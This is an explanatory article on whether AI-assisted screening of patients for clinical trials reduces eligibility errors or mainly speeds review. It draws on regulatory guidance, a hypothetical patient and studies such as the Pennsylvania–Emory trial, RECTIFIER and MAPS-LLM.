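# AI-Assisted Screening of Patients for Clinical Trials: Fewer Errors or Only Faster Review?

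## How patients are screened for clinical trials, and where AI enters

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people who meet eligibility criteria fixed in advance. The trial's protocol, the document that sets out how staff must run it, lists inclusion criteria for who may join and exclusion criteria for who may not. Much of the work of finding eligible patients is reading medical records. In AI-assisted screening, which some hospitals and research sites now use, AI systems do part of this reading, and staff then review, use or complete what the systems produce. These systems are chiefly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Supporters expect fewer wrong decisions. Others see mainly time savings, and some researchers worry that new errors will replace the old ones.

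### From medical record to enrollment

Ruth Calder, a hypothetical patient, is 67 and has non-small-cell lung cancer that has spread beyond the lung. She had chemotherapy with carboplatin and pemetrexed, then pemetrexed alone as maintenance. Her tumor has started to grow again. Her cancer center is a site for a hypothetical trial of a new drug. The protocol's requirements include a tumor measurable on a scan, adequate liver function, no untreated brain metastases, no more than one previous line of chemotherapy, and a score of 0 or 1 on the ECOG scale of physical function, where 0 means fully active and 4 means confined to bed or chair.

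Screening begins with prescreening, in which a clinical research coordinator, who runs the trial day to day, searches the records of the center's lung cancer patients for people who may fit. Ruth does not know about this search yet. *Screening for Research Studies*, guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, allows staff at this stage to read existing records and scans but not to take blood or run any research procedure. It also allows an ethics board to approve the reading without the patient's consent. In early cancer trials, the coordinator usually checks only a limited set of key criteria, according to *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026).

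If Ruth looks like a good candidate, her oncologist or the coordinator contacts her and explains the trial, and if she is interested she signs a consent form. Under *Screening Tests Prior to Study Enrollment* (1998), an information sheet from the FDA, the US drug regulator, investigators must obtain consent before any clinical procedure they perform solely to determine eligibility, but they may use the results of ordinary care without it. They can therefore use the liver test from Ruth's last clinic visit before she signs, but must have her signature before doing an extra brain scan for the trial.

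Patients then undergo formal screening, which consists of a physical examination, blood tests, scans, and a check of every criterion. A patient who does not qualify at this point is called a "screen failure". The investigator, who leads the trial at the site, makes the final eligibility decision for the remaining patients before they can enter the trial.

### Who answers for the decision

The rules for screening come from good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials. Drug regulators agree on its text through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and the current version is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), whose main part took effect in the European Union in July 2025. An investigator may delegate tasks such as prescreening, which is often delegated, but "retains the ultimate responsibility" and must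 oversee the people who do the work. A qualified physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator is responsible for medical decisions in the trial. The investigator must also review, in good time, outside data that bear on eligibility, such as results from a central laboratory. The sponsor, usually the company or institution behind the trial, sends monitors to verify that the site is enrolling only eligible participants.

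Whether the ICH E6(R3) guideline is legally binding depends on the country. The FDA (2025) issued it as final guidance in September 2025, but FDA guidance is not legally binding (Bieze, 2025). In the UK, the law requires trials of medicines to follow the guideline's principles, according to the government's *UK-specific annotations to ICH E6(R3)* (2026). The UK also gives more detail on who may judge eligibility. *Clinical trials for medicines*, updated in April 2026, allows a nurse or pharmacist with the right training and experience to do so if the hospital and the sponsor accept it and a doctor is available for queries. Only a medically qualified person may interpret a patient's condition or future health where that requires medical insight. A team member who is unsure must get medical help before deciding.

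None of these duties passes to software. An AI tool that a site deploys for a trial seems to fall under the ICH guideline's provisions on computerised systems. The site has to validate such systems in proportion to the risk they carry for participants and data. However, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, note that a tool that draws up prescreening lists can influence a regulated trial without appearing in the protocol as something under evaluation. They want sites to keep enough documentation for an inspector to reconstruct a decision that AI influenced.

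### Why the reading is hard

The median number of eligibility criteria per trial rose from 31 in 2001–2005 to 49 in 2016–2020, according to a count cited in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025). Criteria also differ between trials, so a coordinator cannot learn one list and reuse it. *A systematic review of eligibility criteria for phase II clinical trials* (Doherty, Ogunmwonyi and Shotton, 2018) compared 173 lung cancer trials and found that common criteria varied widely. For example, about 79% of the trials excluded patients for abnormal liver function. Checking one patient against one trial takes from about ten minutes, when the criteria are simple, to more than two hours, according to *Piloting an automated clinical trial eligibility surveillance and provider alert system* (2023).

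Hospital records hold some of the facts needed for screening in structured fields, such as date of birth, billing codes and laboratory values, which a computer can search directly. In *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record* (2013), researchers at five hospitals looked for fields that matched the criteria of 15 trials. About half of the patient characteristics had a matching field, and staff had filled it in for two thirds of patients on average, so the data were about 35% complete overall. Age and sex were nearly always recorded, but other illnesses and current medication were recorded for only about one patient in ten. Records have changed since 2013, but they still include free-text notes. The 2023 pilot study cites an experiment on breast cancer trials in which 96% of the information on eligibility appeared only in narrative text. Earlier automated screening relied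 on coded fields and could not use that information.

Some facts needed for screening appear in neither the structured fields nor the notes of a patient's record. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence clinical trial matching system*, a study of 102 Australian lung cancer patients, the records did not show whether 30 of them had measurable disease. If a record doesn't mention hepatitis, the patient may not have it or may not have been tested. A coordinator will reject many suitable patients by treating every gap as a failed criterion, and will send unsuitable ones on to formal screening by treating every gap as a pass.

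### Two kinds of error

A false inclusion is judging an ineligible patient eligible. A false exclusion is judging an eligible patient ineligible, or never finding the patient at all. Suppose a coordinator prescreens 200 patients, of whom 20 truly meet the criteria:

| | Truly eligible | Truly ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged eligible | 16 | 18 (false inclusions) | 34 |
| Judged ineligible | 4 (false exclusions) | 162 | 166 |
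| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly eligible patients whom the coordinator judges eligible, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly ineligible patients whom she judges ineligible, here 162 of 180, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of patients she judges eligible who truly are, here 16 of 34, or 47%.

That last figure depends heavily on how rare eligible patients are. If only 10 of the 200 had been eligible, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given her 8 right names and 19 wrong ones, a positive predictive value of about 30%. Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, is a poor guide for the same reason. The coordinator scores 178 out of 200. Someone who rejected every chart unread would score 180 and find nobody. (All of these measures also need a reference standard, the judgment that counts as correct,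 which usually comes from experts who have agreed on it.)

The two errors have very different consequences. Suppose the coordinator passes Ruth because a CT scan showed nothing in the brain. The University of Michigan's guidance for its researchers covers a similar case: the patient consents, an MRI then finds metastases that the CT missed, and the team removes her from the study. Ruth has had an extra scan, lost some days and been disappointed, and the site has lost money, but she never received the drug. If formal screening had also missed the metastases, the investigator's review or the sponsor's monitors could still have caught the mistake. A false inclusion that gets past all of these checks is serious because it can expose a patient to a risk that the criteria exist to prevent.

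Now suppose Ruth is eligible, but the coordinator rejects her because an old letter, written during a week when she had pneumonia, gives her ECOG score as 2. Nobody calls her, no scan reveals the mistake, and the monitors check eligibility only for patients who were enrolled. Unless her oncologist happens to think of the trial at a later visit, neither Ruth nor the site will learn of the error. The site's figures won't show it either, because a team that follows up only the patients it passed can calculate its positive predictive value but not its sensitivity.

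### How a language model judges a criterion

A record like Ruth's can run to hundreds of pages, most of them irrelevant to any given criterion. Screening systems therefore tend to combine a language model with document retrieval, a search step that selects the passages the model will read. Retrieval keeps the text within the model's input limit and lowers the cost.

The system that Callies and colleagues built at the company Inato is a fairly typical example. A language model first splits the protocol's criteria into single items and drafts a hint for each about where in a record the answer is likely to be. Separately, the software cuts the patient's file into page images, removes identifying details and converts each page into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system uses images because much of a medical file is not plain text;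 in a sample of 1,000 pages from the sites' records, 38% contained a table. To judge a criterion, the software converts its hint into an embedding, fetches the pages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model with the criterion. The model returns one of three verdicts (eligible, not eligible, insufficient information) with a short rationale and quotations from the source. Staff can confirm or correct each verdict.

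For Ruth, part of the output from a system of this kind might look like this:

| Criterion | Verdict | Quoted evidence | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOG score 0 or 1 | Eligible | "Walks the dog daily, ECOG 1" (clinic letter, May) | None |
| No untreated brain metastases | Insufficient information | "No intracranial lesion seen" (CT report, February) | Brain MRI |
| No more than one previous line of chemotherapy | Not eligible | "Carboplatin/pemetrexed completed. Started pemetrexed" (clinic letter, January) | None |

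The third verdict is wrong. Oncologists normally count maintenance treatment as part of the line it continues, so Ruth has had one line of chemotherapy, not two.

Each step can introduce different errors. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) describes the precautions developers take. Systems have to recognize that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" mean the same thing, and that "no history of diabetes" means the patient does not have it. Chronology is harder, because retrieval selects passages by their similarity to the question and can lose the order of events. For example, the letter from Ruth's week of pneumonia matches "ECOG score" as closely as the one from May.

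Quotations make a verdict quick to check, and Morrison and colleagues see them as a way for staff to catch and correct a model's mistakes. A reviewer can tell whether the quoted sentence supports the verdict, but she has to open the chart to find out whether a page the search never fetched would have overturned it.

### Four ways to divide the work

The way a site arranges the work determines whether anyone opens the chart. There are four main arrangements, all for prescreening, and in each the investigator still makes the final decision after formal screening. They differ in what happens to a mistake like the one about Ruth's chemotherapy.

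In the most cautious arrangement, a person reviews every chart alongside the AI's notes. For Ruth, the coordinator sees "not eligible" and the sentence the AI based this on. She should recognize that the sentence describes maintenance treatment and overrule the AI. This check fails if she has got used to agreeing with the software, a tendency known as automation bias.

A site can save far more reading by having the coordinator review only the charts that the AI passes. She can still remove patients the AI wrongly included, but she never sees the charts of eligible patients it missed, such as Ruth. A more cautious design can also include a filter of this sort. Callies and colleagues' system first checks a single retrieved page for relevance and drops patients who plainly have the wrong disease before the full assessment starts.

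The third option is to let the AI decide the clear cases, whether eligible or ineligible, and refer the doubtful ones to a person. Kern's TrialTriage, a prototype so far tried only on synthetic cases, shows how the referral can work. A language model extracts seven facts from a patient's notes, and fixed rules then sort the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. For an ambiguous case, the system emails the investigator to ask for the missing fact and sorts the patient again when the answer arrives. If two requests go unanswered for a total of 48 hours, the case goes to manual review. The system also sends a closing email that asks the investigator to approve every classification. Without a check like this, a person would review a mistaken classification only if the software had marked the case as ambiguous. Ruth's verdict came with a clear quotation and no missing information, so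 the software would probably have treated hers as a clear case.

Finally, the coordinator and the AI can search the same records in parallel, neither seeing the other's results, and the team then reviews every patient whom either of them found. If the AI misses Ruth, the coordinator can still find her. This arrangement adds work, because the coordinator reads as many charts as before and someone must also check the AI's additional candidates, many of whom may be ineligible.

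## The case that AI assistance makes screening more accurate

The case for accuracy rests on the idea that people and AI systems make different mistakes. Suppose a trial accepts patients with an ECOG score of at most 1 and no more than one previous line of treatment. Ruth qualifies, but the coordinator reading her chart stops at an old letter that gives her score as 2, while the AI finds a newer letter, from May, that gives it as 1. The AI counts her maintenance chemotherapy as a second line of treatment, which the coordinator knows is wrong. Either of them alone would have rejected Ruth. If the coordinator accepts the AI's answer on the first criterion and overrules it on the second, Ruth is contacted about the trial.

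The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Coordinators who read charts unaided miss or misread facts that bear on eligibility.
2. AI systems find many of those facts.
3. A coordinator who sees the AI's output can tell when it is right and when it is wrong.
4. So a coordinator with AI makes fewer errors than a coordinator alone or an AI alone.

Researchers who study human–AI teams call the result in step 4 complementarity. Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, which announces a 2026 paper on the subject, defines it as a team outperforming "either humans alone or AI systems alone". Strictly, the pair has to beat the better of the two. If a coordinator becomes more accurate with AI but remains less accurate than the AI alone, the pair has not reached complementarity, and her site would make fewer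 errors if it let the AI decide. The paper's researchers list training, the structure of the task, and trust calibration among the conditions for complementarity. Trust calibration means that people trust a system about as much as it deserves, and the third premise assumes that they do.

### The Pennsylvania and Emory trial

The most direct test of the argument is a randomized trial by Parikh, Kolla and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Emory University, who presented the final analysis in 2025 as *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*. They compared coordinators working with and without an AI system, and also scored the AI alone. The system, made by the company Mendel, used machine learning and hand-built rules to read scanned pages, pick out medical terms and the relations between them, and draw inferences from the text. According to the trial's registry record,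 *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, it gave the coordinator a list of the facts it had extracted and a ranking of the patients most likely to meet a trial's criteria.

The 2024 interim abstract *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* describes a study in which two coordinators read de-identified charts of patients with non-small-cell lung cancer or colorectal cancer. The charts came in blocks of 20, and each coordinator was randomly assigned to see a block with or without the AI's annotations. The coordinator filled in 13 items for each chart, covering the type and stage of the cancer, previous drug treatment, response to treatment, and biomarkers, which are molecular features of a tumor that help determine which drugs may work. Two or three clinicians,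 who did not know which readings had used AI, set the reference standard. An answer counted as accurate only if it matched theirs exactly, according to a later version of the registry record on Syfrah (2024).

The trial therefore measured how well coordinators extract facts, which is the step before judging eligibility. One wrong item out of 13 may or may not change whether a patient qualifies. The score also does not distinguish mistakes that would wrongly include a patient from those that would wrongly exclude one.

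The researchers expected the AI mainly to save time. Their registered hypotheses were that assisted coordinators would be faster and that their accuracy would be "non-inferior", which the interim abstract defines as no more than five percentage points worse. (The team registered the study in August 2024, a month after it had finished, but the interim abstract had already set out this margin.) The results came out almost the other way round:

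| | Coordinator with AI | Coordinator alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, interim analysis (74 charts) | 78.7% | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy, final analysis (356 charts) | 76.1% | 71.5% | Below coordinator alone |
| Biomarker items, final analysis | 91% | 81% | |
| Median time per chart, interim analysis | 34.1 min | 43.9 min | |
| Time per chart, full results | About 37 min | About 37 min | |

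The overall accuracy figures for the final analysis come from *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, an article by Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg in ASCO Daily News, the newspaper of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The article gives a median review time of 32 minutes. The biomarker figures and the 37-minute review time come from *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, a summary that Parikh, the trial's co-leader, wrote when the full results appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The 37 minutes may be a mean, which a few very long charts would pull above the median.

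The accuracy gap between assisted and unaided review grew from 2.0 points in the interim analysis to 4.6 in the final one, and the ten-minute saving disappeared. The gap grew because unaided accuracy fell by about five points and assisted accuracy by less than three. The later charts may have been harder, or the coordinators may have tired. Either way, the interim result, which showed a time saving and no significant gain in overall accuracy, was a poor predictor of the final one.

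A gain of 4.6 points is modest in practice. With 13 items per chart, a coordinator gets about 9.3 right without AI and 9.9 with it, or roughly three more correct items in every five charts. The difference is statistically significant across the charts (p < 0.001), but it is much weaker evidence about coordinators in general because only two took part. How much a person gains from AI depends on their skill, patience and attitude to software, and a study of two people can't show how widely that gain varies, even with hundreds of charts.

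### How good the coordinators were at judging the AI

The trial supports the first premise well. Unaided coordinators got more than a quarter of the items wrong, and the two had agreed only 86% of the time before the trial began. The second premise also holds, even though the AI alone did worse than a person, because an AI can be less accurate overall and still be right where a coordinator is wrong.

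Some arithmetic with the interim figures gives an idea of how the third premise fared. Take 1,000 items, and assume that the coordinator and the AI make their errors independently. Both are right on about 487 items. The AI is right and the coordinator wrong on about 148, and the reverse is true of about 280. On the remaining 85 both are wrong. The assisted coordinator's score then depends on what she does with the 428 items on which exactly one of them is right:

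- If she always keeps her own answer, she stays at 76.7%.
- If she always takes the AI's answer, she drops to 63.5%.
- If she always picks the right one, she reaches 91.5%.

The assisted coordinators scored 78.7%, which on these assumptions means they picked the right answer in about 70% of such conflicts. They would have been right in 65% if they had always kept their own answer, so they could tell good output from bad, but this helped only slightly. The coordinators' errors and the AI's are unlikely to be fully independent, since a badly organized chart will mislead both. If the errors overlap, there were fewer corrections for the AI to make, and the coordinators may have used a larger share of them.

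The results behind this average also differed widely between criteria. The AI helped most with biomarkers and with staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread. Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg report gains on all three parts of the standard staging code, which cover tumor size (T), lymph nodes (N) and distant metastases (M). But Parikh reports that coordinators did worse with the AI than without it on the ECOG score, or performance status.

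Parikh offers two explanations. Where the AI was badly wrong, staff tended to follow it, which is automation bias. Where the AI was right but staff doubted it, the pair did worse than the AI would have done alone. He calls this confirmation bias, though it is also under-reliance, the rejection of correct automated output. So the pair achieved complementarity on the overall score but not on every criterion. The coordinator would have done better alone on performance status, as would the AI on some other items.

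Parikh does not explain why the results for performance status were poor. One possible reason is that the score changes over time, as Ruth's did, while a biomarker result usually comes from a dated laboratory report and stays valid for some time. If software finds a clearly written score from the wrong month, it looks like good evidence to the coordinator.

Mendel's chief executive, Karim Galil, made the commercial case for the third premise in a 2024 interview with the journalist Abigail Beaney. He said the software shows the nurse the passage behind each finding so she can judge whether it is relevant. His example was the abbreviation "ER", which can mean emergency room or estrogen receptor, a breast cancer biomarker. A nurse who sees the sentence will know at once which meaning applies. He also argued that a consistently wrong system is better than one that is occasionally wrong, because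 people can learn how far to trust it.

The trial's results fit both points. A coordinator can catch a misread abbreviation by checking the quotation, but not an outdated ECOG score, because the quoted sentence does state that score. The AI's weaknesses also followed a pattern that a site could learn. A site could display AI findings on biomarkers and staging and have coordinators read performance status themselves. It would have to test that arrangement on new charts first, since the pattern comes from one product and two readers.

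Parikh thinks the AI saved no time because staff stopped searching for information but spent that time checking the AI's work. He suggests that this checking may help prevent over-reliance. If he is right, the accuracy gain depends on checking time that a faster workflow would cut.

### Who paid for the trial

Mendel funded the study. *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, an announcement from Parikh's own center, Emory's Winship Cancer Institute, states that the company had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. Parikh disclosed research funding from Mendel with the interim abstract, and by 2025 he also disclosed consulting for the company and having an ownership interest in it. His nine coauthors on the 2025 abstract reported no relationships with any company.

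The design limits how far these ties could have influenced the result. The researchers assigned the AI at random, the clinicians who set the reference standard did not know which readings had used it, and the researchers reported that the product saved no time and made results worse on one criterion. But the charts came from Mendel's own database, where each patient needed at least five documents to qualify. Software may do better on records its maker has already collected and processed than on those of a hospital that has just installed it.

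Parikh's estimate of the practical benefit needs more caution. In the Winship announcement, he says the improvement could let a busy cancer center screen 10 to 20 more patients each week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. The study found a gain in fact-finding from old, de-identified charts, but it did not observe whether more patients would be offered a trial.

### AI alone against study staff

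Other evidence in favor of AI comes from comparisons in which nobody used the AI's output. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested a system called RECTIFIER at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston. *NEJM AI* published the study later that year. They tested the system on screening for COPILOT-HF, a trial of two ways of managing heart failure patients' medication remotely. Coded data were enough to settle ten of the trial's 23 eligibility criteria, but staff had to check the other 13 (one inclusion and 12 exclusion criteria) in the notes.

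RECTIFIER was a retrieval system like Inato's. For each question, it gave the language model GPT-4 the three most relevant pieces of text from two years of the patient's notes (120 on average), and GPT-4 answered yes or no. When the pieces were small, the system missed a valve replacement and classed the patient as still having severe valve disease. In another case, it missed that a patient had stopped taking a drug for pulmonary hypertension. The researchers settled on larger pieces of about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words.

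They then compared RECTIFIER's answers for 1,894 patients with those that trained but clinically unlicensed staff had recorded during the trial's normal screening. One expert clinician reviewed the charts without seeing either set of answers, and her or his judgment served as the reference standard. For 1,509 of the patients there were enough answers to decide eligibility, and the expert judged 1,162 eligible and 347 ineligible. The last two rows below apply the published rates to those patients:

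| | RECTIFIER | Study staff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on "symptomatic heart failure" | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy across all 13 criteria | 97.9–100% | 91.7–100% |
| Sensitivity for eligibility | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| Specificity for eligibility | 93.9% | 83.6% |
| False exclusions among 1,162 eligible patients | About 90 | About 115 |
| False inclusions among 347 ineligible patients | About 21 | About 57 |

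RECTIFIER outperformed the staff on only one criterion, symptomatic heart failure, and performed similarly on the others, according to Pharmacy Times (2024). Symptomatic heart failure was the only inclusion criterion, and both RECTIFIER and the staff were least accurate on it.

Accuracy is a poor guide when a condition is rare, which makes high accuracy on the 12 exclusion criteria less impressive. Unlu and colleagues therefore also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the expert and about 0 for guessing, however rare the condition. For symptomatic heart failure, it was 0.924 for RECTIFIER and 0.721 for staff. Both did worse on at least one exclusion criterion, with lowest values of 0.837 for RECTIFIER and 0.644 for staff.

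The study favored the software in several ways. The researchers had refined its prompts on 382 other patients from the same trial, checking its answers against expert review, while the staff had no similar preparation. The staff's answers also came from routine work under ordinary time pressure, and they stopped reading a chart as soon as they found one reason to exclude the patient. And even a careful expert, working alone, makes mistakes. Even so, the software's specificity was more than ten points higher than the staff's, and these advantages would have to be large to explain the whole difference.

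A smaller comparison shows that AI's advantage in accuracy depends on which reviewer it is compared with. In 2025, a Cleveland Clinic team presented a test of Dyania Health's medical language model on the records of melanoma patients. The model and two research nurses answered the same eligibility questions, more than 1,000 sets in total, and clinicians determined the correct answers by consensus. *Boosting Oncology Trials* (Sava, 2025) reports that the model scored 95.73%, a nurse who specialized in melanoma 95.11%, and a generalist research nurse 88.09%. The model took two and a half minutes, while the nurses took seven and nine hours.

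The gap between the specialist nurse and the model was about six answers in 1,000. The seven-point gap between the two nurses is larger than the gain from AI in the Pennsylvania and Emory trial, but there was only one nurse of each kind, so it may reflect these two people more than their training. Cleveland Clinic had also invested in Dyania, and the specialist nurse, Christine Vecchio, co-wrote the study. Dyania's chief executive, Eirini Schlosser, compared the setup to a test tube because the model and nurses answered fixed questions and did none of the other work of screening.

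Tests of this kind are accumulating. The ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI may be key to streamline patient allocation to clinical trials* describes one from 2025 in which a language model assessed 108 patients at a unit for early-phase cancer trials. It selected 47, 41 of them correctly, and missed no eligible patient. Such results are good evidence for the second premise. In *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, Aggarwal and Bhatt (2026) conclude from the RECTIFIER study that such systems can cut staff workload "while maintaining or even improving accuracy", provided clinicians oversee them.

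### Why a win for the AI is not yet a win for staff who use it

Unlu and colleagues recommended that a clinician do a final review before anyone contacts a patient, but their figures from the RECTIFIER comparison are for the software alone. Adding the clinician's review could raise or lower accuracy.

Symptomatic heart failure is a good example because the answer is either yes or no. In 1,000 patients, RECTIFIER would make about 21 mistakes and the staff about 83. Suppose these mistakes never fall on the same patient, which gives the staff and the AI the most room to correct each other. A staff member who sees the AI's answers will then disagree with it about 104 patients, and the AI will be right about 83 of them. To do better than she did unaided, she must resolve more than 21 of the 104 disagreements correctly, which she can do by deferring to the AI most of the time. To do better than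 the AI, she must resolve more than 83 correctly, or about 80%. If she overrules the AI whenever they disagree, her accuracy stays at 91.7%, the same as without the AI.

As AI systems improve, staff can benefit from them more easily but have a harder time adding anything. Mendel's software was weaker than the coordinators, so the coordinators in that trial had to avoid being misled by it. To improve on a system stronger than they are, staff would have to recognize its few mistakes without undoing its many correct answers.

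The calculation also depends on the staff member forming her own view first. She may instead read the AI's quotation, find it convincing and never open the rest of the chart. Her errors are then no longer independent of the AI's, and she will miss some mistakes she would have caught without it.

In the melanoma comparison, the generalist nurse had far more to gain from the model's answers than the specialist did. But she is presumably also less able to spot a wrong answer, because catching the model's errors takes much the same knowledge as screening accurately without it. A site that gives AI to its least experienced staff may therefore see the biggest improvement but also have the weakest check on the software.

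### Assisted workflows that did well

Few studies measure how accurately staff screen patients when working with AI. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a National Cancer Institute experiment that found higher accuracy with AI assistance than without it. Mass General Brigham's *AI screening for clinical trial speeds up enrollment* describes a later randomized trial in which staff checked the charts that the AI tool RECTIFIER passed. Both studies provide more evidence about speed than about accuracy.

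Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures for a combined workflow in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*. They tested MSK-MATCH, a system developed at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, on past records of 731 patients and six breast cancer trials. The system decided 61.9% of cases by itself and referred the rest to a person, who received its explanations along with the chart. The whole workflow judged patients' eligibility with 98.6% accuracy, 98.4% sensitivity and 98.7% specificity.

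Rosenthal and colleagues describe this performance as "matching or exceeding" that of people alone and AI alone, which is a somewhat weaker claim than complementarity because "matching" allows for a tie. The workflow also relies on a different third premise. The software has to flag the cases it might get wrong, because nobody reviews the rest, whereas in the Pennsylvania and Emory trial the coordinator had to notice the AI's errors.

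A team can also rely less on the third premise by having people and AI search separately. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, where a board of specialists looks for trials that might suit individual cancer patients. For 27 patients between February and July 2026, clinical reviewers and a system called TrialGPT 2.0 each listed candidate trials from the same information, and the board chose from both lists. Trials that only the AI had found made up 69% of the board's final recommendations. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose by 90.9%, which in a group of 27 means from 11 to 21.

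This is strong support for the first two premises. Because the reviewers worked in parallel with the AI, its list could not have made them search less carefully, although the board still had to judge what it proposed. Part of the gain probably came from the AI covering more trials, since there were 1,871 to consider and no reviewer can read that many protocols for each patient. A coordinator who prescreens for a single trial has a narrower task, checking many charts against one protocol. The board also had to choose which trials to recommend, and Fang and colleagues point out that a patient may be eligible for many trials of which only a few are worth recommending.

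## The case that AI assistance mainly makes screening faster

AI assistance may mainly make screening faster because a coordinator still makes the decision. If she checks the AI's output and then decides much as she would have alone, her accuracy will stay about the same, and she will only have less to read. That would still be valuable, because many sites have more charts than they have time to read.

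The Pennsylvania and Emory trial is poor evidence for this view because review time did not change. A study at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and another at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) fit this view much better, though the two teams measured different kinds of speed.

### Three measures of speed

A tool can improve one of three measures of screening speed without changing the others. Minutes per chart is the time a person spends on one patient's record. Time to determination is the calendar time until the team decides whether a patient is eligible, including the days or weeks the chart spends waiting. Weekly throughput is the number of patients a team screens in a week.

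Suppose Ruth's coordinator has 200 charts to prescreen and 20 hours a week to do it. Each chart takes 30 minutes, and Ruth's is 150th in the pile.

| Arrangement | Minutes per chart | Ruth's chart settled in | Patients screened in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | Week 4 | 40 |
| AI shortens each reading, and she reads more charts | 20 | Week 3 | 60 |
| AI shortens each reading, and she does other work | 20 | Week 4 | 40 |
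| AI reads all 200 charts, and she reads the 40 it passes | 30 | Week 1 | 200 |

In the last row, the reviewer reads no faster than before. All the time saved comes from 160 charts she never opens. If the AI wrongly rejects Ruth, Ruth's chart is also settled in the first week.

Vendors have confused these measures. IBM described a test of Watson for Clinical Trial Matching at Highlands Oncology Group, a community cancer center in Arkansas. Coordinators took 110 minutes to process 90 patients without Watson, or about 73 seconds each, and Watson cut the time by 78%. *Clinical Trials Data facing Oncology Professionals v2* (2019), a marketing sheet from the software company SCC, gives the manual screening time as "approximately 110 minutes per patient". That figure seems to come from the Highlands test, in which case it is 90 times too high.

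The time saved at Highlands also came largely from charts that nobody had to read. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *AI drives 80% increase in clinical trial enrollment* (2018), IBM's Kyu Rhee said Watson had automatically removed 94% of the patients who did not match. Beck, Rammage and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, published the formal evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Optimizing Eligibility Screening for Clinical Trials* (2020).

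### The randomized RECTIFIER trial

The best evidence on time to determination comes from MAPS-LLM, a randomized trial of RECTIFIER published in *JAMA* in 2025. RECTIFIER is a GPT-4 system that had already matched or beaten study staff on old heart failure records. The team that developed it ran MAPS-LLM inside another trial, COPILOT-HF, which was still recruiting.

A search of coded hospital data first identified possible candidates, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 of these patients to manual or AI-assisted screening. Staff read the charts in the manual group, while in the AI group RECTIFIER analyzed the notes and staff did a short final review of the charts it had passed. Patient navigators then phoned everyone judged eligible and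 invited them to join. They did not know which method had selected a patient, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*.

| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Judged eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those judged eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

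HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports a subdistribution hazard ratio of 1.78 for time to eligibility determination, the primary outcome, and 1.79 for enrollment. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups reach an event. Statisticians use the subdistribution version when another outcome can prevent the event, as a finding of "ineligible" presumably did here.

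A ratio of this kind rises when staff make decisions sooner, but also when they judge more patients eligible. The final percentages in the table alone would produce a ratio of about 1.7, so the figure of 1.78 largely reflects the gap between 458 and 284. It does not mean that staff decided 78% faster on each chart. Neither Mass General Brigham nor HealthDay reports minutes per chart or total staff hours.

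### Why the AI group produced more eligible patients

Random assignment makes two large groups similar, so each should have contained about the same number of truly eligible patients. But staff identified 174 more patients as eligible in the AI group. The manual staff may not have reached all their charts before the trial ended, in which case the gap would reflect only speed. They may instead have wrongly rejected eligible patients, which would mean AI assistance improved accuracy. Many of the extra patients in the AI group may also have been ineligible.

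The first explanation is the best supported. According to Mass General Brigham's announcement, both methods ran "over a set period of time". If staff judged patients eligible at the AI group's rate of 20.4%, they would have found 284 eligible patients after reading about 62% of their charts.

The error rates from the earlier RECTIFIER comparison also suggest that staff in the manual group left many charts unread. If a fifth of 2,240 patients (roughly the size of each group) were eligible, staff who read every chart would pass about 700 patients at those rates, and the software about 520. The manual group would have had the longer list because the staff's lower specificity would have produced more false inclusions. Instead, its list was much shorter than the AI group's, with only 284 names. Staff review in the AI group complicates the comparison, and the two studies had different mixes of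 patients, but so short a list is still hard to explain if staff read every chart.

The enrollment figures help test the third explanation. A slightly larger share of candidates enrolled in the AI group than in the other group, 7.6% compared with 6.7%. If most of the 174 extra patients had been ineligible and the later checks had worked, the AI group's share should have been smaller. The figures therefore suggest that the extra patients were about as suitable as the others.

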